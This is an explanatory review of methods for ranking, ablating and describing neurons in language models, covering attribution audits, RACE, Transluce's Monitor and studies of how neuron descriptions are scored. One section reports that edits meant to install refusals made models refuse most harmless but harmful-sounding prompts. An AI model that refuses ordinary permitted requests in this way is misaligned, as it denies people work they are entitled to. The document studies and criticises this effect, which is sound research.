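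| Score | Spearman, 8 texts against 128 | Jaccard overlap of the 30% selections | Perplexity, lowest 30% zeroed | Perplexity, highest 30% zeroed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wanda | 0.9998 | 0.98 | 360,083 | 976,078 |
| Mean activation | 0.994 | 0.93 | 139,874 | 930,749 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.965 | 0.76 | 97.8 | 1.4 million |
| Consensus | 0.945 | 0.73 | 66.1 | 1.5 million |
| LRP | 0.913 | 0.64 | 830 | 8.3 million |
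| Random | – | – | 762,286 | 645,432 |

Mean activation gave almost the same ranking from 8 texts as from 128, yet zeroing the rows it ranked lowest raised Llama 3.1's perplexity to about 128,000. This is slightly worse than giving the same probability to each of the model's roughly 128,000 tokens. Integrated gradients produced a less stable ranking, but zeroing the rows it ranked lowest did far less harm. The same pattern held in Qwen3-8B, a Chinese open model.

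A score can be stable because it hardly depends on the data. Wanda's scores come largely from the weights, which are the same whatever texts the user picks. The figures also somewhat overstate every method's stability, because the 8 texts were among the 128. Comparing two samples with no texts in common would be a stricter test.

Even with integrated gradients, zeroing the 30% of rows ranked least important raised perplexity ninefold and lowered average accuracy on eight standard tests from 67% to 38%, compared with about 30% for a ruined model. The difference between methods matters more in practice when only 10% of the rows are zeroed, when perplexity was 18 with integrated gradients and 8,689 with mean activation.

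#### The two ends of a ranking

Eswar and colleagues summarise validity as a gap, the perplexity after zeroing the highest rows minus the perplexity after zeroing the lowest. LRP has by far the largest gap, but every figure in the last column of the table belongs to a model that does worse than guessing, so the difference between one million and eight million means little. Mean activation also has a large positive gap, of 790,875, and someone who looked only at the gap might think it valid.

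A ranking can be more reliable at one end than the other. In Llama-3.2-1B, a smaller model, zeroing the top 5% of rows by mean activation raised perplexity from 16.5 to about 298,000, compared with 260,000 with integrated gradients and 15,100 with random rows. Mean activation was therefore about as good as integrated gradients at finding rows that the model can't work well without. Its ranking was less reliable at the bottom, which a user would discover only by testing the lowest-ranked rows.

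#### Choosing the right layers or the right rows

A method can beat random selection just by taking more rows from layers that can spare them. To check this, the researchers zeroed random rows while keeping the number in each layer the same as in a method's own selection:

| Model and method | Perplexity, method's own rows | Perplexity, random rows with the same number in each layer |
|---|---|---|
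| Llama-3.1-8B, integrated gradients | 98 | 1,301 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, LRP | 830 | 459 |
| Qwen3-8B, integrated gradients | 229 | 3,239 |
| Qwen3-8B, LRP | 724 | 649 |

Integrated gradients clearly picked better rows within each layer than chance would, but LRP did not. Random rows in the same layers did slightly less damage than the rows LRP ranked lowest, so LRP's whole advantage over ordinary random selection came from how it spread the rows over the layers. Eswar and colleagues compare both controls with the consensus score's 66 and correctly conclude that the choice of layers alone doesn't explain the consensus result.

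The effect of the layers may also explain much of mean activation's failure. The audit sorts rows from all matrices into one list, and outputs from different matrices can differ greatly in scale. A method that ranks by size could then fill its bottom 30% with rows from a few matrices that have small outputs. The audit doesn't test this explanation, but a user could by ranking the rows within each matrix.

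The researchers also tried zeroing only the rows that both attribution methods placed in their lowest 30%. In Llama-3.1-8B, this left perplexity almost unchanged, at 10.7. This zeroes fewer than 30% of the rows, so the comparison with the other scores isn't quite fair, but checking that two methods agree looks like an easy safeguard for anyone who wants to delete part of a model.

### Installing refusals by zeroing rows

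A ranking that identifies generally dispensable rows may fail to find the rows responsible for a particular behaviour. In the second part of the audit, Eswar and colleagues tried to make four instruction-following models refuse harmful requests more often, using only the zeroing of rows. The requests concerned hate, crime, adult content, medicine and law.

For scoring, they used matched pairs of harmful and harmless prompts and combined three quantities for each row:

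```
margin = logits of words that begin a refusal
         - logits of words that begin a compliant answer

score  = (how much the row lowers the margin on harmful prompts)
         - (how much it lowers the margin on harmless prompts)
         - λ * (the row's importance for ordinary text)
```

The formula uses each quantity's rank within the row's layer. A high-scoring row pushes the model towards compliance mainly when the request is harmful, so zeroing that row should push the model towards refusal. The last term protects rows that the model needs for everything else.

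The researchers then compared LRP's rows in Llama-3.1-8B with three sets of random rows, again with the same number in each layer. The table shows how many of 500 new harmful prompts the edited model refused:

| Area | LRP's rows | Random rows, average of three sets | Random rows, highest of three |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hate | 81% | 27% | 39% |
| Crime | 93% | 26% | 36% |
| Adult content | 50% | 4% | 8% |
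| Medicine | 77% | 0.3% | 0.4% |
| Law | 56% | 0.5% | 1.4% |

Without any edit, the model refused 49% of the hateful requests and 2% of the legal ones. Zeroing the rows chosen by integrated gradients also increased refusals in every area. Zeroing the rows chosen by mean activation reduced refusals, to 12% for hateful requests.

#### What three random controls can show

A permutation p-value is the usual way to compare one selected set with many random ones:

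```
p = (1 + number of random sets with an effect at least as large)
    / (1 + number of random sets)
```

With three random sets, the lowest possible p-value is 1/4, or 0.25, however large the difference. Reaching 0.05 takes 19 sets, and reaching 0.01 takes 99. LRP's rows beat all three controls in all five areas, which would be unlikely by chance if the areas were independent, but they aren't. In Qwen3-8B, for example, the rows for hate and crime had a Jaccard overlap of 0.45. The size of the differences, which range from 46 to 77 percentage points, is more convincing than their consistency. More controls would show how much random sets vary.

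The comparison also favours LRP because the random sets had to use settings chosen for LRP. The researchers tried 36 combinations of λ and the number of rows, and reported the one with the most refusals among those that met limits on perplexity and on refusals of harmless prompts. To make the test fair, they could run the same search for every random set, or choose the settings on one group of prompts and report results on another. Neighbouring settings gave refusal rates within about 10 to 20 points of the best, so this bias can't account for the whole difference.

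#### Transfer and the cost of the edit

On SorryBench, a separate collection of harmful requests, the model edited with LRP refused 94% of the hateful requests and 86% of the criminal ones. Zeroing random rows, with the number of rows chosen separately, gave 78% and 84%. SorryBench therefore hardly distinguishes a good selection from a random one, at least for crime, which weakens this part of the evidence for transfer.

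The edits also caused over-refusal that the main test did not detect. After LRP's edit for hate, Llama-3.1-8B refused only 0.4% of the matched harmless prompts, which made the edit look specific. But on OR-Bench-Hard, a set of 1,000 harmless prompts that sound harmful, its refusal rate rose from about 30% to 78%. Across the attribution methods and areas, the refusal rate on this set after editing was between 57% and 88%.

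Accuracy on school mathematics problems fell from 51% to 29% after the edit for hate and to 19% after the edit for crime, although perplexity rose by no more than four points. The LRP edits for medicine and law zeroed a tenth of all rows, and mathematics accuracy fell to zero. Zeroing a random 1% of the rows also lowered it to about 8%, so this skill seems to be fragile in general, not just sensitive to edits of rows involved in refusal. A user who needs it has to measure it directly, because perplexity barely reflects its loss.

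#### Different rows, same behaviour

LRP and integrated gradients both installed refusals, but the Jaccard overlap between their top 1% of rows was only 3% to 6% in every model and area, compared with 0.5% expected by chance. This means that about 6 to 11 of every 100 rows in one set were also in the other.

Eswar and colleagues conclude that refusal is redundant, so that zeroing any one of many different sets of rows has much the same effect. This seems likely, but they don't rule out the possibility that the few rows the sets share cause most of the effect. Zeroing only the shared rows, and then only the unshared ones, would distinguish the two explanations. Either way, it would be misleading to call the top rows of one ranking "the refusal neurons".

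The better method also varied by model. Integrated gradients installed more refusals in nine of ten comparisons on Llama-3.2-1B and Llama-3.2-3B. On Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen3-8B together, each method installed more in five of ten comparisons. Some of these differences were tiny, such as 66.6% against 66.2%, but the advantage of integrated gradients on the smaller models didn't carry over to the larger ones. The researchers advise validating a method on the model where it will be used.

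### Transfer to other data

Neuron numbers have no shared meaning across separately trained models, so only the method can transfer between them. Within one model, a ranking computed on one kind of text may also work on another. To test this, the audit computed the scores on C4, a collection of web pages, and again measured perplexity on Wikipedia text. With integrated gradients, zeroing the lowest 30% of rows gave a perplexity of 206 instead of 98. Perplexity rose less with the consensus score, from 66 to 85. Mean activation gave nearly the same ranking on both collections, with a Spearman correlation of 0.993, but it was still useless for choosing which rows to zero, with a perplexity of 264,304.

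Rankings for a narrow task can transfer much less well. *A Mechanistic Study of AI-Text Detection Neurons in Frozen BERT* (2026) looked for neurons in BERT that help to recognise machine-written text, with a separate search for each model that had written the text. The average overlap between the resulting sets of neurons was 0.073, compared with about 0.003 by chance. The sets often favour the same layer, which raises the overlap expected by chance, but a rough calculation suggests that the chance figure would still less than double. The sets therefore evidently share some neurons for reasons other than chance.

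But an average overlap of 0.073 is still low in absolute terms, and the overlap clearly depended on the type of model. Sets for different instruction-tuned models had overlaps of 0.08 to 0.24, while no overlap between an instruction-tuned model and a base model exceeded 0.05. A detector built on neurons for one type of model might therefore miss text written by the other. Overlap above chance shows that two sets are related, but one can stand in for the other only as far as they overlap.

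### RACE and its lower-bound score

Averages can hide a neuron that matters enormously on a few texts and not at all on the rest. Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *RACE*, proposed a score meant to favour neurons that contribute consistently. At each token, it measures how far a neuron pushes in the direction of its block's total output. It then takes a cautious estimate of the average:

```
e     = a * (v · u)      # a = activation, v = output vector
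                         # u = direction of the block's output, length 1
mean  = average of e over all tokens in the sample
error = uncertainty of that average, roughly (spread of e) / sqrt(n)

score = max(0, mean - t * error)      # t is about 1.65
```

The score is the lower end of a range for the neuron's true average, so noisy or scarce evidence lowers it. The full method starts from a weak assumption that the average is zero, which matters only for small samples. It needs no gradients, and scoring adds less computation than the model's forward pass. Like other scores based on a block's output, this score doesn't reflect what later layers do with that output.

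The penalty for inconsistency almost disappears in large samples. The formula penalises uncertainty about a neuron's average, and a large sample can give a precise estimate of the average for even a very erratic neuron. Suppose a steady neuron has an average of 0.5 and a spread of 0.5, and an erratic one has an average of 0.6 and a spread of 3. With 100 tokens, the steady neuron ranks higher, with a score of about 0.41 against 0.10. With n = 98,560, as in the main experiment on code, the scores are about 0.50 and 0.58, so the erratic neuron ranks higher.

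Setting n to 98,560, the number of tokens, also makes the average look more certain than it is, because tokens in the same answer aren't independent. The tokens came from the model's answers to 378 programming problems, so calculating one value per answer and using n = 378 would give a more realistic lower bound.

#### Overlap by sample size

Wang and colleagues measured how quickly the ranking settles in Qwen3-4B. They compared the top 1% of MLP neurons in each layer from smaller samples with the top 1% from all 378 problems of MBPP+, a Python benchmark:

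| Problems in the sample | Jaccard overlap with the full sample |
|---|---|
| 10 | 0.58 |
| 50 | 0.71 |
| 100 | 0.82 |
| 200 | 0.89 |
| 300 | 0.92 |

As in the audit, the smaller samples are subsets of the full one. The overlap at 300 problems is bound to be high because they make up 79% of the full sample. The overlap of 0.58 at 10 problems is more impressive, since the overlap expected by chance is 0.005.

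#### One benchmark at zero, another at 74%

The researchers then zeroed the top five MLP neurons in each of Qwen3-4B's 36 layers, 180 in total:

| Benchmark | Subject | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| MBPP+ (used for the ranking) | Python | 82.3% | 74.3% |
| HumanEval+ | Python | 83.5% | 0.0% |
| MATH-500 | Mathematics | 94.4% | 92.8% |
| AMC | Mathematics | 87.3% | 82.8% |
| MMLU-Redux | General knowledge | 81.4% | 81.8% |
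| GPQA | Science | 45.5% | 44.9% |

Wang and colleagues treat the collapse on HumanEval+ as a sign that the ranking captures programming in general. But the score on MBPP+, the benchmark used to choose the neurons, fell by only eight points. A loss of programming ability should have lowered that score much more, and it would probably have left a few easy HumanEval+ problems solved. The edit may instead have broken a step that every HumanEval+ answer needs, such as presenting the finished function in the form that the grading program expects. Any explanation is an inference, because the researchers don't analyse the failed answers.

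Two other results fit this reading. Zeroing the top neurons by mean activation had a similar effect, with 3.7% on HumanEval+ and 81.8% on MBPP+. The 180 neurons are also far from specific to code, since zeroing them raised perplexity by 264% on MBPP+ and by 741% on Wikipedia text. Reading twenty of the failed answers would probably show whether this reading is right.

The study's specificity index averages the relative drops on the two code benchmarks, which is a poor summary when MBPP+ falls by 10% and HumanEval+ by 100%. The index is the logarithm of a ratio, the average relative drop on these two benchmarks divided by the average relative drop on the other four, with 0.01 added to the denominator. It was 2.91, the highest of any method in this experiment, but would have been about 1.2 if HumanEval+ had fallen only as much as MBPP+ in relative terms.

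#### Filtering out general-purpose neurons

The evidence improves when the researchers exclude neurons that also rank highly on Wikipedia text. They varied the share of the remaining neurons to zero in each layer:

| MLP neurons zeroed per layer | MBPP+ | HumanEval+ |
|---|---|---|
| None | 82.3% | 83.5% |
| 0.10% | 75.9% | 82.9% |
| 0.25% | 64.3% | 75.6% |
| 0.50% | 59.3% | 40.2% |
| 0.75% | 33.9% | 23.2% |
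| 1.00% | 3.2% | 1.2% |

Scores on both code benchmarks now fall, and the gradual decline is harder to attribute to a single broken step. At 1%, the model still scored 85% on MATH-500 and 82% on MMLU-Redux, but its AMC score fell from 87% to 75%. Perplexity rose by 77% on MBPP+ and by 3% on Wikipedia text. The Wikipedia figure alone is weak evidence because the filter used Wikipedia to decide which neurons to spare, but filtering with a different collection of web text gave nearly the same benchmark scores.

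The tables compare RACE with several other scores but include no random control, such as zeroing random neurons in the same layers. Zeroing the neurons picked by some of the other scores did little damage to code performance, which suggests that zeroing just any 1% of neurons wouldn't have the effect seen with RACE. Zeroing a hundred matched random sets would test this directly.

A smaller experiment shows how the choice of test cases can hide a side effect. The researchers tried to suppress Python comprehensions, a compact way of building lists. After they zeroed ten neurons per layer, the number of MBPP+ answers with a comprehension fell from 55 to 16, and 87.5% of those 16 were correct. They conclude that the edit largely preserved correctness. But that percentage excludes answers without a comprehension, and two of the five failed answers shown in the paper are broken attempts at writing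 one. In one, a function that should square every number in a list refers to a variable that doesn't exist. The researchers should have measured the share of correct answers across all the problems.

### Testing hundreds of thousands of neurons

If a user tests each of Llama-3.1-8B's 458,752 neurons at the 5% level and none of them matters, about 22,900 will still look significant. If 500 neurons do matter and the test finds all of them, the list of significant neurons will also include about 22,900 false positives, so about 98% of the list will be wrong.

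The Bonferroni correction divides the 5% threshold by the number of tests, which limits the chance of any false positive in the list to 5%. Each neuron would then need a p-value below about 0.0000001, and a permutation test would need more than nine million shuffles to produce a value that low. *In Search of Grandmother Cells* (2026), which tests links between neurons and concepts in models for tabular data, avoids shuffling by calculating its p-values from a formula before applying a Bonferroni correction. The formula assumes that the scores of different neurons are independent, which is often untrue in a trained network.

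A gentler approach controls the false discovery rate, the expected share of false positives in the final list. The Benjamini–Hochberg procedure works like this:

```
sort the m p-values from lowest to highest: p1, p2, ..., pm
find the largest i for which  pi <= (i / m) * q
select neurons 1 to i
```

With q = 0.05 and 1,000 selected neurons, about 50 would be false positives on average. *The Statistical Compass* (2026) recommends this correction for screening, where a few errors are tolerable, and a stricter one for confirming a claim. It also warns that the guarantee can fail if the tests depend on each other or the data influenced the choice of what to test.

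A variant called Benjamini–Yekutieli allows for any kind of dependence between tests. It divides the threshold by 1 + 1/2 + ... + 1/m, where m is the number of tests. For 458,752 neurons, this sum is about 13.6. *Inferring Active Neural Circuits Using Diffusion Scores* (2026) used the method to look for connections among 80 biological neurons. There are 6,320 possible directed connections among 80 neurons, and about 316 would pass an uncorrected 5% test by chance.

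No correction accounts for choices the user makes after seeing the results. *How to Do Statistical Evaluations in ECE/CS Papers* (2026) points out that picking the metric, the cut-off or the subset afterwards amounts to running many unreported tests. It advises fixing these choices in advance and reporting every configuration, including the unfavourable ones.

For most uses of a ranking, it is simpler to choose the top neurons on one set of prompts and test them as a group on another set. This is one test instead of 458,752, so it needs no correction for multiple comparisons. The result supports a claim about the group, not about each neuron in it, but that is enough for someone who plans to ablate the whole group.

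### A test procedure

These steps go roughly from cheap to expensive, so a bad ranking should fail early.

1. Write down the behaviour, the target, the number of neurons, the replacement value and the result that would count as success. Divide the prompts into three groups: one for ranking, one for choosing settings and one for the final test.
2. Rank the neurons on at least five separate samples from the first group. Calculate the overlap of the selected sets, and compare it with random sets that have the same number of neurons in each layer. If the overlap is close to chance, collect more data or combine the samples. Low overlap doesn't prove that an edit will fail, because different sets may work equally well, but it does rule out claims about individual neurons.
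3. Ablate the top-ranked neurons in the running model, then the same number from the bottom of the list. If the bottom neurons matter as much, discard the ranking. Start with small numbers, since two ruined models can't be compared.
4. Choose the number of neurons and any other settings on the second group of prompts, and then leave them alone.
5. On the third group, compare the selected neurons with at least 99 random sets matched by layer. With 300 prompts and 50 forward passes per second, 100 sets take about ten minutes. Report the p-value, the size of the effect and the range of the random results.
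6. Test behaviour that should stay the same. Include near misses, such as harmless prompts that sound harmful, and fragile skills such as mathematics. Report each benchmark separately, and read some of the answers, especially where a score has dropped to zero.
7. Repeat steps 5 and 6 on prompts from another source, with different wording and a different format.
8. Start again from step 2 for a different model, or after further training of the same one.

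## Using neuron tools to debug a model

When a model makes a strange mistake, a developer can use a neuron tool to look for the cause. In 2024, Transluce used its Monitor interface to investigate why Llama-3.1-8B says that 9.8 is less than 9.11. The interface showed clusters of neurons labelled as relating to Bible verses and September 11th. After Transluce removed the influence of these neurons, accuracy rose by 21 percentage points.

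### From a wrong answer to a suspected cause

An analysis of this kind has four steps:

1. The user asks a question and gets a wrong answer.
2. The interface finds the neurons most relevant to that answer and looks up a written description of each one.
3. An automatic "linter" groups neurons with related descriptions into clusters.
4. The user suppresses a cluster and asks the question again.

The labels suggest that the model may be treating 9.11 and 9.8 as verses or dates. Verse 9:11 comes after verse 9:8, and 11 September comes after 8 September, so the model might call 9.11 bigger.

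In a comment on *Introducing Transluce*, a letter from the organisation's founders, a user described a similar repair. Llama had answered that "berry" contains no r's. Monitor showed neuron clusters about currency and Indian cities, apparently because "Rs" is an abbreviation for rupees. With those neurons suppressed, Llama correctly counted two. This is a single example, but it shows how easily people can build an explanation from the labels.

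### What a successful repair proves

If accuracy rises when a user suppresses a cluster, the cluster affects the answers, but its label may still be wrong.

The size of the gain is also hard to interpret without the starting accuracy. Suppose a test contains only pairs like 9.8 and 9.11, and the model gets 20% of them right. Damage that made it guess at random would raise accuracy by 30 points, to 50%, without repairing anything. A good test also includes pairs like 9.2 and 9.85, where the usual mistake gives the right answer and a guessing model would do worse. The user should also run the test with a matched random control.

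The most informative side effects to test are those the neurons' labels suggest. After the repair, the model should still be able to quote Bible verses, put dates in order and answer that version 9.11 of a program usually comes after version 9.8.

#### A different repair for the same error

*Even Heads Fix Odd Errors* (Sandoval, 2025) traced an error in the instruction-following version of Llama-3.1-8B to the attention block in layer 10. The model always answered "Which is bigger: 9.8 or 9.11?" wrongly in one prompt layout and correctly in another. Copying the attention block's output from a correct run into a failing one repaired the answer, and copying it from a failing run into a correct one produced the error. Copying only the output of the same layer's MLP block did not repair the answer.

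Sandoval also selected eight MLP neurons in layers 7 to 15 that were more active in the failing layout, and shifted them towards their values in the working one. This failed completely. The failure doesn't refute Transluce's result, because Sandoval chose his neurons by their activations and not by their descriptions. But if both successful repairs are real, a user can correct the same error in at least two places, so the place where a repair works may not be where the fault is.

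The evidence for Sandoval's account is weaker than it looks. The paper reports 1,000 successes in 1,000 trials, but the trials repeated one question at temperature zero, where the model always picks its most likely next token, so they amount to little more than a single trial. Only two of the five pairs of numbers clearly produced the error, and the repair worked for one of those two. The paper also contradicts itself about the prompts, because its main text lists the question-and-answer layout as failing while an appendix prints it as the working one.

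#### Testing the explanations with new questions

*Numeracy in Large Language Models* (2026) attributes such errors to the way models split text into tokens, without mentioning the Bible or September 11th. A model often receives 9.11 as "9", "." and "11", and 9.9 as "9", "." and "9", so it may compare 11 with 9.

*Language Models Encode Numbers Using Digit Representations in Base 10* (2024) argues that models store numbers digit by digit instead of as quantities. In one test, Llama 3 8B compared whole numbers that differed in one digit. It was wrong 6% of the time when the units differed, 3% when the tens did and 8% when the hundreds did. A model that stored quantities should have made the fewest errors on the hundreds, where the two numbers are furthest apart.

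A user can compare some of these explanations by changing only the question. The table shows which of them predict that the model will call the second number bigger:

| Pair | Dates | Bible verses | Comparing the tokens after the point |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9.8 and 9.11 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| 40.8 and 40.11 | No | Yes | Yes |
| 160.8 and 160.11 | No | No | Yes |

No date contains the number 40, and no book of the Bible has 160 chapters. If the error rate were the same in all three rows, we could explain the errors without dates or verses. A real test would use many pairs per row.

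All three explanations predict errors on two of Sandoval's five pairs, 8.7 against 8.12 and 3.4 against 3.25, but the model got both right in both layouts. It may fail on 9.11 because that number often appears in text about the attacks. That would fit Transluce's September 11th cluster, but it would not explain why the model also failed on 10.9 against 10.11.

### How neurons get their descriptions

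Transluce's diagnosis depends on the labels. Choi, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Automatic Neuron Description*, explain how Transluce produced descriptions for every MLP neuron in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct:

```
run the model on a large collection of chats and web pages
keep the excerpts on which the neuron is most active

repeat 25 times:
    show 10 to 20 of these excerpts, with the active tokens marked,
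    to an explainer model, which writes a description

for each description:
    a simulator model reads the description and 25 new excerpts
    and predicts the neuron's activation on every token, from 0 to 10
    score = correlation of predicted and actual activations

keep the description with the highest score
```

The procedure runs separately for positive and negative activations, so every neuron gets two descriptions. The total cost was about $21,000, or less than five cents per neuron.

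Writing several descriptions of a neuron matters because most of them can be poor. For neuron 8883 in layer 31, one description mentioned stability and reliability and scored 0.08. Another listed word fragments such as "ab", "stab" and "LAB" and scored 0.86. Both would look reasonable to someone who had seen only the word "stable".

On 100 neurons, the automatic descriptions scored 0.61 on average, compared with 0.55 for a human expert's. The comparison favours the automatic method, which could choose from 25 descriptions per neuron, while the expert wrote about three. The scores also depend on the simulator, which Choi and colleagues had trained on descriptions from a similar explainer. When they used an ordinary language model instead, the averages fell to 0.38 and 0.34, respectively.

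The procedure's main weakness is that it describes only a neuron's strongest activations. Choi and colleagues acknowledge that neurons that strongly influence an answer may have activations outside that range, where the description may not apply. They also report using Monitor to find "bible" neurons that were active on text unrelated to the Bible.

In the 9.8 case, for example, suppose a neuron responds most strongly to references such as "John 3:16" and more weakly to any two numbers joined by punctuation. The neuron's description would mention only Bible verses. Suppressing the neuron might well improve the model's arithmetic, but the error would have nothing to do with the Bible.

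### Convincing examples that mislead

The strongest examples can suggest a clear meaning that disappears on other texts. Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues (2021), in *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT*, listed the ten sentences that most activated each of 25 neurons in BERT. These were dimensions of the last layer's output, not MLP neurons. The sentences came from four collections, and the meaning of neuron 221 seemed to change with the collection:

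| Source of the sentences | What the top sentences had in common |
|---|---|
| Questions from the website Quora | They asked about the meaning of a song |
| Wikipedia passages | They began with a date and described an event |
| Novels | Someone took an object out of a pocket, coat or briefcase |

Each neuron showed an average of 2.5 different patterns across the collections, so anyone who had looked at only one collection would have had a confident but incomplete explanation.

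Patterns were also common for random directions, which are arbitrary mixtures of all the dimensions. Two annotators both found a pattern in 82% of the lists for random directions and 80% of the lists for neurons, but in only 14% of the lists of randomly chosen sentences. Bolukbasi and colleagues suggest that BERT places similar sentences close together, so the sentences furthest along almost any direction tend to resemble each other. The annotators also differed greatly in how many patterns they saw.

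Transluce's mixture of chats and web pages is broader than any of these collections, but a mixture can also hide the problem, because the list of top examples fills up with whichever kind of text produces the highest activations. A user can check a label by listing the top examples separately for several kinds of text, including prompts like the one the model failed on.

### High scores for wrong descriptions

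A description's score often fails to reveal such mistakes. In *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons*, Huang, Geiger and colleagues (2023) examined descriptions that OpenAI researchers had earlier generated with GPT-4 for 300,000 neurons of GPT-2 XL. They sampled 300 descriptions with scores of at least 0.8. For each one, they wrote sentences that fitted the description and checked whether the neuron was active on them. They also collected text on which the neuron was active and checked whether it fitted the description.

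The neurons were active on 64% of the text that fitted their descriptions. Only half of the text that activated them fitted those descriptions. A neuron described as responding to days of the week was active on "Wednesday" in one sentence but not on "Thursday" in another. Within this group, higher scores did not go with more accurate descriptions.

Huang and colleagues show how this can happen. Suppose a neuron is active only on "2000", but its description reads "the years 2000 and 2001". The scoring procedure uses five excerpts with high activations, all of which contain "2000", and five random excerpts. If one excerpt in a thousand contains "2001", the random ones will expose the mistake only about 0.5% of the time. Otherwise, the wrong description can get a perfect score.

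#### Testing the score itself

Oikarinen, Yan and Weng (2025), in *Evaluating Neuron Explanations*, use a simple example to compare scores. A neuron is active on pictures of pets. The test set has two dogs, a cat, a bear, a monkey and a flamingo:

| Description | Share of active pictures that fit | Share of fitting pictures that are active | Jaccard overlap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dog | 0.67 | 1 | 0.67 |
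| Cat | 0.33 | 1 | 0.33 |
| Pet | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Animal | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

The score in the second column doesn't distinguish "pet" from "animal", which is too broad, and the score in the third doesn't distinguish it from "dog" or "cat", which are too narrow. Only the Jaccard overlap identifies "pet" as the right description.

The researchers turned this into two tests that can be applied to any score. The first deletes a random half of a correct set of labels, which makes the description too narrow. The second adds random labels to the original set until it doubles in size, which makes the description too broad. A reliable score should fall in both tests. Only five of the 18 scores passed: correlation, cosine similarity, F1, Jaccard overlap and the area under the precision-recall curve.

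Correlation passed this test only when the examples were a fair sample. Adding the false labels lowered the score for more than 99% of neurons with fair sampling, but for only 60% when half of the examples came from the neuron's highest activations. Fair sampling also made it much easier to distinguish correct descriptions from wrong ones on neurons whose function was already known, such as those whose output identifies the object in a picture.

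Transluce's scoring used 20 top excerpts and five random ones, an even more uneven mixture, so it probably scores broad descriptions too highly. Choi and colleagues say that steering needs more precise descriptions that also identify related contexts where a neuron is not relevant.

With uneven samples, a simulator can also get a fairly high score just by recognising the top excerpts, without predicting which words activate the neuron. Chen (2026), in *Scoring Explanations Without Reading Them*, demonstrated this on 400 of OpenAI's GPT-2 XL neurons, whose data files always list the top excerpts first. A rule that predicted high activation throughout the first five excerpts, and none elsewhere, reached an average correlation of 0.227. GPT-4, which saw the descriptions but not the order of the excerpts, reached 0.160.

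The descriptions still contain information. When Chen gave another model the wrong neuron's description, the score dropped from 0.197 to 0.017. Comparing a description's score with the score for one shuffled from another neuron is therefore a simple safeguard. This matters to many users because Neuronpedia now offers 1.3 million community-contributed descriptions.

#### Descriptions as a guide to intervention

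An accurate description of when a neuron is active may still be a poor guide to what the neuron does. Huang and colleagues tested this with prompts such as "The year after 2023 is". They replaced the activations of selected neurons with those from "The year after 2000 is" and checked whether the model answered 2001. Other tasks involved units, verb tenses and capital cities.

Neurons chosen by their GPT-4 descriptions worked about as well as random ones in most tasks. Those described as responding to numbers did better than random ones, which is mildly encouraging for the 9.8 case. But neurons chosen because their recorded activations tracked the relevant words worked far better in every task. The researchers never found a task in which changing a single neuron was enough.

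Transluce's descriptions are newer and cover a different model, so they may be better guides. A user can test this by comparing a cluster chosen by its label with the same number of neurons chosen by an attribution score. *ADAG* (2026) traces the neurons involved in an output, groups them and describes each group automatically. Its developers checked that the groups affect what the model writes.

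### What happens when people use these tools

A tool with imperfect labels might still help people find faults in a model. Labarta, Dreyer and colleagues (2026), in *From Attribution to Action*, interviewed eight machine-learning researchers and engineers while they debugged CLIP, a model that matches images with text. Their tool, SemanticLens, works on sparse autoencoder features instead of neurons. It ranks the features by activation times gradient, shows images that activate each one, and lets the user suppress a feature or strengthen it up to twofold.

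The participants worked on two faults. In one, words written on an image made the model misidentify the object. In the other, replacing a man with a woman in a picture made the model predict a lower-status job. The participants first saw only the ranked features and then received the steering controls.

| Outcome | Writing on the image | Gender and jobs |
|---|---|---|
| Recognised the fault | 7 of 8 | 8 of 8 |
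| Identified the responsible feature | 6 of 8 | 7 of 8 |
| Corrected the prediction | 8 of 8 | 8 of 8 |
| Average number of attempts | 2.1 | 1.5 |

One participant corrected the first fault on the fourth attempt without recognising what was wrong, which shows that trial and error can repair an output without a diagnosis. That is enough for someone who needs a single correct prediction, but not for a developer who wants to know when the fault will return.

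Steering changed how people justified their trust. Six of the eight participants based it on how the model responded to their changes, rather than only on whether an explanation sounded plausible. Most found the example images useful, but four called the written descriptions confusing. Only one understood that the slider multiplied a feature's activation. Three worried that changing one feature would affect others, and one suggested showing next to each correction how much damage it did elsewhere.

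This is very little evidence. Even with eight successes out of eight, the true success rate could still be about 63%. Both faults were visible in the pictures, and nobody attempted the tasks without the tool. The steering phase always came second, so practice may explain part of the change in reasoning. One participant asked for a fault that people could not have found on their own.

Labarta and colleagues knew of only two earlier studies that measured how people respond to steering. In one, 12 people answered questions mainly about the usability of an interface. In the other, 190 people reported whether they could perceive emotions that researchers had steered into a model's text. Neither study measured whether steering helps people find the cause of a fault.

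### Faults with a known cause

Nobody knows for certain what causes the 9.8 error, so it is hard to tell whether a diagnosis is right. Researchers can avoid this by planting a fault. For example, they could train a model to compare numbers wrongly whenever a prompt mentions a month, then ask analysts who don't know this to find the cause.

A useful experiment would give analysts models with planted faults, letting some use a neuron tool and others only send prompts. Researchers would record how often each group identified the planted cause and how long it took. They would also include unaltered models to check whether the tool points to a plausible cause even when no fault was planted. A planted fault may be easier to locate than a natural one, so success would not guarantee the same results on errors such as misjudging whether 9.8 or 9.11 is larger.

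The CLIP study has part of this design. Its researchers knew what caused the faults, but the faults were obvious and there was no comparison group without the tool. Liu and Chen planted the hidden pathways described earlier to test whether interventions in language models were valid, not whether people could diagnose a fault.

Planting a known effect can also expose a weak test. Chen checked whether a flaw in how scoring examples are built changes which features appear best explained, and found no sign that it does. He then planted such a flaw in half of 43 features and repeated the test on 200 random draws. The test missed the planted flaw every time, so the original negative result is weak evidence that the rankings are sound.

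### Neuron tools and cheaper remedies

Before editing neurons, a developer can try changing the prompt. In Sandoval's experiments, a different prompt layout lowered the error rate on comparing 9.8 with 9.11 from 100% to 0%, while steering eight neurons failed. This direct comparison covers only one question and one way of choosing neurons. Changing the prompt helps only when the developer controls it. For comparing decimals, a short piece of ordinary code would be more reliable than either method.

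Fine-tuning can correct a whole class of errors, but it needs training examples and can have side effects of its own. *LLMs Know More About Numbers than They Can Say* (2026) offers some evidence that it can help. The researchers asked models to compare numbers written in different notations. Probes could read the correct comparison from the models' internal states fairly accurately, but the models' answers were right only 50% to 70% of the time. Training the models to represent the comparison better also improved their answers.

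Here, looking inside the models helped to choose the remedy. A probe can help to distinguish a model that lacks the information from one that has it but fails to use it, which can't be determined from a wrong answer alone. This doesn't mean that editing a few neurons would have worked as well as the training.

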